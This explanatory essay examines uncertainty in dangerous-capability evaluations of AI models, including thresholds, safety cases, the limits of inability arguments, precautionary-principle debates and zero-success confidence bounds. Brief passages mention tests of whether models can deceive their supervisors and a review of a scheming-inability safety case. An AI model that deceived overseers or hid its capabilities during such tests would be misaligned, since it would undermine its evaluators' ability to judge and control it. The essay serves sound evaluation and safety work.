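# Statistical and non-statistical uncertainty in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

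## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation decide, and what can it be uncertain about?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would make serious harm easier. The models tested are mostly large general-purpose systems, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that companies typically test whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated attacks on computer networks, or carry out AI research and development on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people who supervise it. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

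Developers run these evaluations, usually through a team separate from the one that builds the model, and bring in outside specialists for the harder ones. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as the non-profit METR run their own. Testing can begin while a model is still in training, when a few quick measurements show whether it is improving faster than its predecessors. The main round usually comes after training and before release, although developers sometimes keep testing after giving trusted partners limited access. Automated tests take days, while a closer study of a model that seems near a concerning level of capability can take a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. Developers mostly skip the full procedure for models they expect to fall well short of the state of the art.

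### The main kinds of test

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. LAB-Bench, for instance, covers practical tasks in biology research, and a developer can compare a model's score with that of human experts. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions in September 2024, two months after the benchmark came out. Experts with internet access scored about 79%.

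A score like that is only an indirect measure of the danger people fear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that it would be unethical to test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so evaluators test whether the model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. The exam is a proxy task, meaning one that evaluators can feasibly run and whose results should track the dangerous ability.

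Agent tasks come closer to real work. Evaluators give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it work through a problem over many steps in an isolated environment. In cybersecurity, the usual format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag". Grading is easy because evaluators only need to check whether the model has retrieved the string.

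In red-teaming, human experts play the attacker, probing the model by hand and changing tactics as they learn what works. This makes the exercise slower than a benchmark and harder to repeat exactly. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of novices access to the model and leave a second group with ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well the two groups complete a task. The difference is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum report calls studies of this type the most direct measure of risk widely available, but also extremely expensive. They can miss a real effect if the trial is small, or overstate the risk if it gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a criminal would struggle to get.

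### From a score to a decision

The decision depends on whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such thresholds as allowing a risky activity to go ahead if the model's capabilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and adequate safeguards are in place. The paper distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation, for example, limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper argues that risk thresholds are better in principle, because capability is only a proxy for risk and leaves out factors such as how many people would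 want to misuse the model. But it recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

A result below the threshold supports an "inability argument", the argument that a model is safe enough because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to rest on inability arguments, but they also expected these arguments to stop working eventually. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm.

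*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument for cyberattacks step by step. The evaluator first describes the easiest ways the model could contribute to serious harm, because a model incapable of those is unlikely to manage anything harder. In one example, a "technical non-expert", ranked below a cybersecurity apprentice, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice would. The evaluator then turns this scenario into capture-the-flag tasks and sets a passing score, ideally by having real apprentices attempt the same tasks. After testing the model, the evaluator has to show that it fell short of the passing score and that it performed as well as it could. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, extra tools and further training.

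Each of these steps can fail. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure gives evaluators an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. In a few places they also assume claims without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every important reason why a test might show less than a model can do.

The deeper difficulty is that tests are much better at showing that a capability is present than that it is absent, which is what the argument needs to show. One successful break-in shows that a model can break into a test system, but a failure shows only that this model did not succeed with these tools on these tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses Carl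 Sagan's line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to make a similar point about red teams that find nothing.

Taken literally, Sagan's line goes too far. A failed search is evidence, and how much depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. One can write this as a ratio:

L = P(model fails | it lacks the ability) / P(model fails | it has the ability)

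A model without the ability will nearly always fail the test, so how much an evaluator learns from a failure depends mainly on how often a capable model would fail too. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure is about 20 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, which makes it good evidence that the model lacks the ability. If a capable model would fail half the time, because it lacked the right tools or because the tasks didn't measure the ability, a failure is only about twice as likely from an incapable model.

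In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's published safety case. They declined to report numerical probabilities because these were too subjective. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the corresponding abilities in actual use.

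Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can, in principle, avoid this problem when the worry is misuse by people. The evaluator then only needs to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, for example by working with a version that has had no safety training, and does not need to know everything the model could ever do. This is easier to claim against an amateur than against a state, and the evaluator loses the advantage if the attackers obtain the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard.

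### Fifty failed tasks

A hypothetical case shows what can produce a low score. A developer has decided that any model able to solve 20% of a certain class of hard capture-the-flag tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. Its testers run a model on fifty such tasks, and it solves none of them.

The model may have scored zero through bad luck. A model that could solve one task in twenty-five would still score zero about one time in eight, although a model near the 20% threshold would be very unlikely to do so. This is statistical uncertainty, the error that comes from seeing only a sample of trials or tasks. It shrinks as the sample grows, and the testers can calculate by how much.

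The zero may also mislead because the test measured the wrong thing. Perhaps each task involves one small program, whereas a real intruder moves through a whole network over several days. Perhaps the scoring script rejects correct solutions, or the testers gave the model poor tools. The Frontier Model Forum report acknowledges that capture-the-flag exercises cover only limited aspects of real cyber threats. Doubt about the assumptions testers use to get from "0 of 50" to "this model is not dangerous" is called model uncertainty, where "model" means the analysis and not the AI. Even five thousand more tasks of the same design would not reduce this uncertainty. A different kind of evidence can, such as an uplift study that tests whether people do perform badly when helped by models with low scores.

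Finally, an evaluation may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts can list from past experience, and novel ones made possible by AI, which experts may be unable to foresee and therefore unable to test for. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and notices biological threats that human experts miss. Such cases illustrate fundamental uncertainty, which is ignorance of possibilities that nobody has listed or given a probability. Nobody can give a true example in advance, because a danger that has been named is no longer unlisted. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for novel attacks after release and withdrawing the model if they appear, but admit that harm could come faster than anyone could respond.

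Model uncertainty and fundamental uncertainty together make up non-statistical uncertainty, which more trials of the same kind do not reduce. The border between the two shifts, because once somebody suspects that the tests miss a particular danger, people can argue about how likely it is and write a task for it. The distinction between non-statistical uncertainty and statistical error is firmer and applies well beyond AI. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a book on statistics, notes that uncertainty in a working system is more than a standard error, the usual measure of sampling error. It lists misspecified models, measurement error and selection bias among the other sources, and says that only some of these uncertainties can be expressed as probabilities.

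### Margins and factors

A developer who takes these doubts seriously can refuse to let results come too close to the line. A safety margin is a distance required between the measured result and the threshold, to allow for error and change. The decision rule is then that the measured result plus the margin must stay below the threshold:

m + s < T

where m is the result, s the margin and T the threshold. Suppose a second model solves 4 of the 50 tasks, or 8%. With a margin of 10 percentage points the developer compares 18% with the threshold of 20%, and the model passes. Setting a stricter threshold does the same job, since requiring m to stay below T − s is the same rule. When Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" as a remedy for imperfect elicitation, they are in effect asking for a margin.

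*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) defines the margin of safety as the gap in difficulty between the hardest task a model can do and the dangerous task. It recommends a large gap because later improvements in tools can make an old model more capable. Barnett and Thiergart discuss a "safety buffer" between early warning signs and the dangerous ability, which is supposed to give developers time to react as models improve. They doubt that developers can rely on it, since the warning signs and the dangerous ability might appear at the same time.

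An uncertainty factor is a fixed number that multiplies or divides a measured value to create a margin. With a factor k, the rule becomes k × m < T. For the model that scored 8%, a factor of 3 gives 24%, and the model fails. The margin is now (k − 1) × m, so it grows with the result, whereas an added margin stays the same size. For the first model, which scored 0 of 50, an added margin of 10 points still works, but a factor applied to the raw score gives no protection because any multiple of zero is zero. The testers would have to apply the factor to something else, such as the highest success rate that is plausible given the data.

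Factors suit quantities that have no natural ceiling and grow by multiples. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the threshold were 40 hours and a model measured 8, a factor of 4 would give 32 hours, and the model would pass because 32 is below 40. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by a factor k is the same as adding a margin of log k, because log(k × m) = log k + log m.

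### What a wrong decision costs

Whichever form it takes, a larger margin makes the developer less likely to miss a danger but more likely to restrict a harmless model. A developer that misses a danger may release a model that helps someone do serious harm. How bad this is depends partly on whether the release can be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already copied. Restricting a harmless model can hold back useful work, because the ability that could help a terrorist develop toxins may be the same one that helps scientists develop medicines. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can end up with thresholds that are too strict if they consider only whether a capability could cause harm and ignore how likely the harm is.

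The Frontier Model Forum report advises developers to err on the side of caution, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running additional tests. This is hard to dispute when caution means a few more weeks of testing, but holding back a useful model for a year is a much greater loss than those few weeks.

The textbook way to decide whether to restrict a model is to compare expected losses. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the loss from missing the danger and R the loss from a needless restriction. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of p × M, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R. Restriction therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than R / (R + M). If M is 99 times R, the developer should restrict the model at any probability above 1%. But the developer still has to estimate p, and a test result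 provides an estimate only if the developer trusts the assumptions behind the test and has listed the dangers that matter.

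## Why do precautionary critics distrust quantitative risk assessment?

Quantitative risk assessment puts numbers on the probability and size of a harm so that a regulator or company can weigh it against the benefits of going ahead. Its precautionary critics, mostly environmental scientists and philosophers, think the estimates tend to include only the uncertainty that is easiest to measure. They defend versions of the precautionary principle. In *The precautionary principle*, a World Health Organization volume, Martuzzi and Tickner (2004) define it as the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against serious or irreversible threats to health or ecosystems.

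The precautionary principle began in German environmental policy, and versions of it differ a good deal in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 only bars using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, calls this version weak because it would not necessarily rule out risky research. A stronger statement, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, called for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

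### What a confidence interval leaves out

Scientists usually report uncertainty as a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, or as a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Both account for chance variation in the sample. Kriebel, Tickner and colleagues (2001), in *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Science*, argue that in observational studies of complex, poorly understood systems, this variation "may be the least important source of uncertainty". They think measurement errors, a badly chosen statistical model and biases in how researchers ran the study could matter more.

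Precautionary critics give the example of a study of whether a contaminant harms the reproduction of fish. The researchers would typically report the sampling error around the association they found, but not how far they might have mismeasured the contaminant or whether another statistical model would have changed the answer. If their instrument reads 30% too low, measuring 10,000 fish instead of 100 makes the confidence interval for the average level about ten times narrower, but still around the wrong value.

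Kriebel and colleagues offer no figures on how large these other errors usually are, so their "may be" should be read literally. In a small, well-run experiment, sampling error could easily be the largest problem. They make a stronger case about how people read the results. Trained scientists may allow for the missing uncertainty, but officials and the public can take the published interval as the best estimate of the total uncertainty. As a remedy, Kriebel and colleagues want researchers to routinely publish sensitivity analyses, which repeat the analysis under different assumptions and show how much the result changes.

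A sensitivity analysis does not help if the researchers have asked the wrong question. For example, when residents near a power plant worry about their health, a scientist might turn that worry into an answerable question, such as whether the plant's emissions exceed current standards. The answer may be accurate but not address the residents' worry. Kriebel and colleagues call an accurate answer to the wrong problem a Type III error.

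Defenders of existing regulation reply that it already allows for such errors through safety factors, also called uncertainty factors, by which regulators divide a measured dose to set the permitted one. Kriebel and colleagues list this objection but leave the full answer to other writers. They do cite mercury levels that make some freshwater fish unsafe for pregnant women as a sign that the regulatory process isn't working. That is weak evidence against safety factors, since the fault may lie in emission rules or enforcement. The objection holds for a known hazard with a measured dose, where a large enough factor can allow for a lot of error, but it fails for a hazard that nobody has tested for, because there is no measured dose to divide.

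### False alarms and missed dangers

Kriebel and colleagues find a bias even in how researchers ordinarily handle sampling error. A test can find an effect that does not exist (a false alarm, or Type I error) or miss a real one (a Type II error). By convention, researchers hold the false-alarm rate to 5% but often accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect. This makes sense for a scientist who wants to keep spurious discoveries out of journals. But when the test is for harm from a poison in drinking water, the same convention means accepting a miss rate four times as high as the false-alarm rate.

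An obvious reply is that nobody has to use those rates, and a regulator can set the test to favour safety. This is correct, and it can cost less than one might expect. For a simple one-sided test with normally distributed errors, the sample size needed to detect a given effect is proportional to

(z₁ + z₂)²

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the two error rates, about 1.64 for 5% and 0.84 for 20%. Swapping the rates leaves the sum unchanged, so a study with a 20% false-alarm rate and a 5% chance of missing the danger needs no more data than the conventional one. Holding both rates to 5% takes about 75% more.

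Kriebel and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask whether researchers should set the two error rates explicitly, according to the study's purpose. They are also sympathetic to Bayesian statistics, in which stronger data shift a prior belief further and there is no fixed cut-off. So the reply resolves the complaint about error rates, but not the problem of the instrument that reads 30% too low, because both error rates hold only if the measurements and the statistical model are sound.

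### Who has to prove what

When a study is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Kriebel and colleagues illustrate this with mobile phones on aircraft. A study commissioned by the US Federal Aviation Administration found no evidence that passengers' electronic devices interfered with aircraft systems, but the agency kept its ban because it had no strong evidence of safety either. This left the burden of proof with those who wanted to lift the ban, and Kriebel and colleagues expect most people to agree with that choice.

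They then imagine that passengers had always used their phones in flight and that a few unexplained malfunctions had occurred. A ban would now have an economic cost, and someone would probably demand a cost-benefit analysis, which would depend on a risk that is very hard to estimate. The physical danger could be the same in both histories, but different people would have to produce the evidence. They think society too often lets potentially harmful activities continue because scientists require high confidence before recognising harm, and they want to shift the burden of proof to the people who create the hazard.

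A regulator can decide against a product without estimating a probability of harm, as Denmark's environment agency did with a softener used in plastic toys. Until 1999, many toys made for chewing contained the softener, which belongs to a family of chemicals that includes several known to harm reproduction in animals. Evidence of harm to humans was weak, and manufacturers pointed to forty years of use without apparent ill effects. But forty years of use is little evidence against reproductive harm unless someone has looked for it. The agency decided against the softener because young children were exposed to it, there was evidence of toxicity in animals, alternatives existed, and the product served no necessary function.

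The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to such reasoning. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes him as writing that the precautionary principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between", because there are risks on all sides. If any unproven danger is enough to stop an action, the alternative must be stopped too. A replacement softener may also be toxic, and a ban on a new medicine leaves patients with the disease.

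*Environmental Risk Analysis* (Sprenger, 2012) describes how the philosopher Martin Peterson reached a related conclusion formally. He showed that rules such as "always prefer the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome" conflict with ordinary principles of rational choice, under which a large gain in the chance of a good outcome can make up for a tiny increase in the chance of a fatal one. For example, if medicine A kills one patient in 10,000 and cures the rest of a painful disease, while medicine B kills one in 10,001 and cures nobody, the rule requires choosing B.

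Some defenders of the precautionary principle answer by claiming less for it. Saunders (2006), in *Precautionary Tools for Reshaping Environmental Policy*, a review of the book of that name, agrees that the principle is not sufficient for making decisions and adds that, as far as he knows, nobody ever said it was. This avoids the contradiction but leaves the principle less able to guide decisions. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that the burden-of-proof version gives no guidance on how to respond when there are both risks and benefits. Luján and Todt, in *Precaution*, note that the principle can be used to justify either regulating a technology or leaving it alone.

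Sunstein's objection therefore refutes precaution as a general rule that ranks options by their dangers alone. It does not refute the Danish agency's reasoning, because the agency compared the softener with its alternatives and considered what children would lose without it. It also does not refute the more modest point that somebody has to decide which way to err when the evidence is inconclusive, and that the usual scientific convention already errs in one direction. Precautionary critics still need a way to tell which uncertain dangers deserve special treatment.

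### Dangers without probabilities

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that risk analysts too often act as if they were in a casino, where a gambler at a fair roulette table can calculate every probability. An explorer entering an unmapped jungle knows that there are tigers and snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and the jungle may also hold dangerous species that nobody has heard of. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) calls treating the jungle like the casino the "tuxedo syndrome" and warns that it gives an illusion of control.

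Nuclear reactors show how the illusion can arise. Severe accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past accidents, so they list chains of events that could cause one and multiply the probabilities along each chain. Suppose an accident requires two safety valves to fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves, such as bad maintenance or extreme heat, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 5,000, fifty times higher. Hansson adds that no method can identify every chain of events, so the estimate omits any that the engineers did not think of. He still considers the analysis useful for finding weak points.

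In this report's terms, the valve calculation has model uncertainty, and the missing chains are an example of fundamental uncertainty. Other critics classify uncertainty differently. For any hazard, Andrew Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, asks whether there is a good basis for assigning probabilities and whether people know and agree on what the outcomes are.

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes unknown or disputed |
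|---|---|---|
| **Good basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No good basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling reserves "risk" for cases where ordinary calculation works. He uses "uncertainty" for known dangers whose probability we can't estimate, such as an explorer's chance of meeting tigers, and "ignorance" for dangers we haven't thought of, such as an undiscovered species. "Ambiguity" is disagreement about the outcomes themselves. For example, people may agree on how likely a new crop is to displace small farms but disagree about whether that is a harm, and more data won't settle the question.

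For model uncertainty, Stirling opposes reducing several defensible estimates to a single number. *Framing 'fracking'*, a study of British attitudes to shale gas, describes his general remedy as precaution combined with diversity, which means considering alternative technologies and including a wider range of people in the discussion. The STEPS Centre, a research centre at Sussex, also stresses flexibility and responsiveness in its account of his position. This approach is his answer to ignorance, because a society that has kept several technologies going can abandon one that turns out badly. But the advice does not specify how large a margin a regulator should require, and it is hard to follow when an activity cannot be reversed.

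The sociologist Brian Wynne added indeterminacy to the list. Some outcomes are open because they depend on what people will do, and risk assessors may assume an answer without saying so. Toxicologists can measure a pesticide's toxicity carefully, but the harm the pesticide does also depends on whether farm workers wear the protective clothing that the assessors assumed they would. Wynne recommends stating such assumptions openly and letting people who know the working conditions challenge them, which addresses model uncertainty directly. For dangers nobody has thought of, he can recommend only humility about what further research will settle.

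Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) wrote *Defining Uncertainty* to give analysts who advise governments a common vocabulary. They classify an uncertainty partly by its location, such as the problem's boundaries, the model's structure, the input data or the computer code. They also grade its level on a scale from certainty to total ignorance, where people do not know what they do not know. The levels between are, in order, statistical uncertainty, which analysts can express in probabilities; scenario uncertainty, where they can describe what might happen but not how likely it is; and recognised ignorance.

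Walker and colleagues recommend filling in a matrix of the locations and levels of uncertainty for each study. If most of the doubt concerns the structure of the model, spending the budget on more precise inputs will do little good. For deep uncertainty about the future, they describe the common practice of testing policies against several plausible scenarios. They also caution that research can increase uncertainty by revealing processes nobody had noticed. A matrix can record recognised ignorance, but an entry for total ignorance only reminds the reader that the list is incomplete.

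### Checking a decision against several models

Jan Sprenger, a philosopher of science, proposes a test of precaution that addresses model uncertainty. He applies precaution to the science behind a decision instead of treating it as a rule for choosing between actions. In his view, a decision to accept an environmental hazard is precautionary if the hazard may be negligible according to several models with different structures. A single model with that result is not enough, even if it is the best available.

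Sprenger's main example is climate policy. In 1991 the economist William Nordhaus used an economic model to argue that, unless climate damage was high, the best policy was to cut greenhouse gas emissions very little. His model left out some possible consequences, such as political tension over water shortages. Later work, including Nicholas Stern's 2007 review, found that the benefits of immediate cuts clearly outweighed the costs. Sprenger argues that basing policy on Nordhaus's model alone would have been incautious even if everyone had considered it the best model.

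When only one model is usable, Sprenger suggests checking how wrong its inputs can be before the decision turns out badly. Conservationists faced such a choice in the 1980s, when they could move Sumatran rhinos, create a new reserve for them or breed them in captivity. In a simplified version of the figures, captive breeding has an expected utility of about 0.16, nearly twice that of either alternative. Policymakers adopted it on the scientists' recommendation, and the results were disastrous. Captive breeding was especially vulnerable to accidents in the small captive population, and the analysis had relied on rough expert guesses about how likely those were.

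A later reanalysis used a method called info-gap, which gives each option a robustness score:

robustness = the largest error in the estimates at which the worst outcome is still acceptable

Captive breeding was the better choice only if the original estimates were nearly right. With larger errors, a new reserve was safer. The researchers already knew the outcome when they did this analysis, so the case illustrates the method but is only weak evidence that it works. Sprenger also accepts the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich's criticism that the method explores errors around the first estimate and gives little protection if that estimate is wildly wrong. Comparing different models has a similar weakness, because models that leave out the same thing can all give the same wrong answer.

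### Which unknown dangers to take seriously

Dangers that no model includes require something other than quantitative assessment. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better than the common one and will eventually replace it everywhere. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry, he thinks it would be reasonable to refuse to release the worm, because there may be effects that nobody has been able to think of. But this worry applies to any action, so he proposes four informal criteria for when it deserves attention.

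- **Asymmetry:** the action must be more uncertain than leaving things alone. A new bridge might start a war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might the decision not to build it.
- **Novelty:** unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested phenomena.
- **No limits in space or time:** an effect that cannot spread or persist is less urgent.
- **Interference with a complex system in balance:** after a large disturbance, an ecosystem may not recover.

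The earthworm meets all four criteria. They also resolve much of Sunstein's objection, because where action and inaction are equally uncertain, precaution is no reason to choose either. But they leave plenty of room for argument. Hansson gives an example of what can be lost through too much caution. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and destroy life. If scientists had stopped their experiments, they might never have learned that polywater does not exist.

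Hansson advises engineers to install sprinklers even if the calculated chance of fire is too low to justify the cost, because the calculation may have missed a cause of fire. Unlike more analysis, sprinklers help even if nobody predicted the cause, though they don't protect against other hazards such as floods.

### When a mistake would be permanent

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define more sharply than Hansson when the principle applies. They would use it only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, as with the extinction of humanity. They call this ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. For local and recoverable harm, even if severe, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

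Part of their argument concerns repetition. If each exposure carries an independent probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin within n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, ten thousand exposures give a 63% chance of ruin, and fifty thousand give more than 99%. A risk that looks reasonable once therefore leads almost certainly to ruin if people keep taking it. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it extends over all future time. The expected harm is then infinite at any probability above zero, and no finite benefit can compensate for it. They put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes to run such a risk and require near-certainty of safety.

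They are therefore willing to judge small-scale use of nuclear power by its costs and benefits, because the harm would be local and scientists have studied it extensively. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread beyond control and have entered much of the food supply.

Precautionary critics also have an answer to the objection that their principle would forbid everyday actions. A person who crosses the road risks one life, and the harm does not spread to everyone else. Life has also survived trillions of small variations in nature, which the critics take as evidence that everyday actions carry practically no risk of ruin. This answers the objection, but the argument has other weaknesses. The repetition formula assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and people learn enough to halve it at every exposure, the total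 never exceeds 1 in 5,000. Treating ruin as infinite harm also makes it impossible to compare two options that both carry some risk of it, since the expected harm is infinite whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The calculation therefore cannot guide someone who believes that both a new crop and its alternative are global dangers.

Placing a technology in the ruin category also depends on a judgement about how harm spreads. Taleb and colleagues think that science can reliably determine whether a risk is systemic without knowing its details. For modified crops, this is the point in dispute, so the classification is itself subject to model uncertainty. Their distinction between recoverable and irreversible harm still holds despite these objections. Regulators have much more reason to demand evidence beforehand when they cannot reverse a decision than when they can correct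 it and learn from the mistake.

A related worry is Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets their way by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. The title refers to the idea that the larger the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be for a warning to deserve attention. The paper concedes that the claimed probabilities rest on rough expert judgement, but considers this unavoidable, as it was for the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost. This answers the objection only if the experts' figures deserve some trust.

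### When the calculation may be wrong

A group of experts might report that a modified microbe has a 1 in 100 million chance of becoming dangerous. Hansson remarks that for the official who receives this report, the important question may be how certain the experts' conclusion is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put his point into a formula. A calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability of harm has two parts:

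P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of harm if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under 1 in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Reducing the calculated risk to 1 in a billion would barely change the total, because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

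The same correction hardly matters for large risks. If the calculated risk were 10%, these numbers would change it to 9.91%. The correction matters most for claims of extreme safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the safety of particle colliders spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the real risk would be about 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but at least 10²⁸ times larger than the physicist's figure.

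A safety analysis could plausibly have around a 1% chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and transcription. These figures are only loose guides to the reliability of a safety analysis, because many such errors don't change a paper's conclusion and safety analysts may check their work more carefully.

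Ord and colleagues also give examples from physics. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The safety case for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout history without destroying the Earth. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only make the argument in a world that has survived, so survival alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was probably safe even though the original argument was flawed.

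The weakest term in the formula is the probability of harm if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest to estimate. A sensible starting point is the probability one would have assigned before hearing the argument. For dropping a pencil, this is practically zero, and a flawed proof that pencils are safe would not change it. For a microbe related to known pathogens, it might be quite high. In the worked example, lowering this probability from 1% to 1 in a million would remove the hundredfold increase. The formula therefore shows that a very small calculated risk cannot simply be accepted as the real risk, but it does not establish how large the real risk is.

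Ord and colleagues argue that if experts calculate a risk near zero and their argument is flawed, the true risk can be much higher than the estimate but hardly any lower. They add that although some chance of error always remains, a second, independent argument reduces it. If each argument has a 1% chance of a flaw, both fail together only once in 10,000 times, and the extra risk in the example falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. As with Hansson's valves, this multiplication is valid only if the two arguments do not share a cause of failure, such as the same data or the same mistaken theory.

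## What can statistics establish when a model fails a dangerous task?

In the earlier hypothetical case, a model solved none of fifty hard capture-the-flag tasks, and the developer's threshold was 20%. Suppose that the fifty are a random sample of the tasks the developer cares about, that the scoring script works, and that the attempts are independent, so that success on one doesn't make success on another more likely. Then fifty failures put an upper limit on the model's plausible success rate across the tasks the developer cares about.

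### The limit after zero successes

If the model solves such tasks at a rate p, it fails n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the rate at which an unbroken run of failures would be just unlikely enough to dismiss. By convention they set that probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a true success rate of 5.8% would fail all fifty tasks about one time in twenty, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. When a model fails all fifty, 5.8% is therefore the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The 95% describes how often the method produces a limit at or above the true rate. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 5.8% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

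The limit is roughly 3/n, or 6% for fifty tasks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was spreading at the time, and some surgeons claimed that none of their patients had died.

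| Trials, all failed | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Fifty failures are therefore more than enough for a threshold of 20%. If the developer were worried about a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the testers would need 299 failures in a row. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, they would need 2,995.

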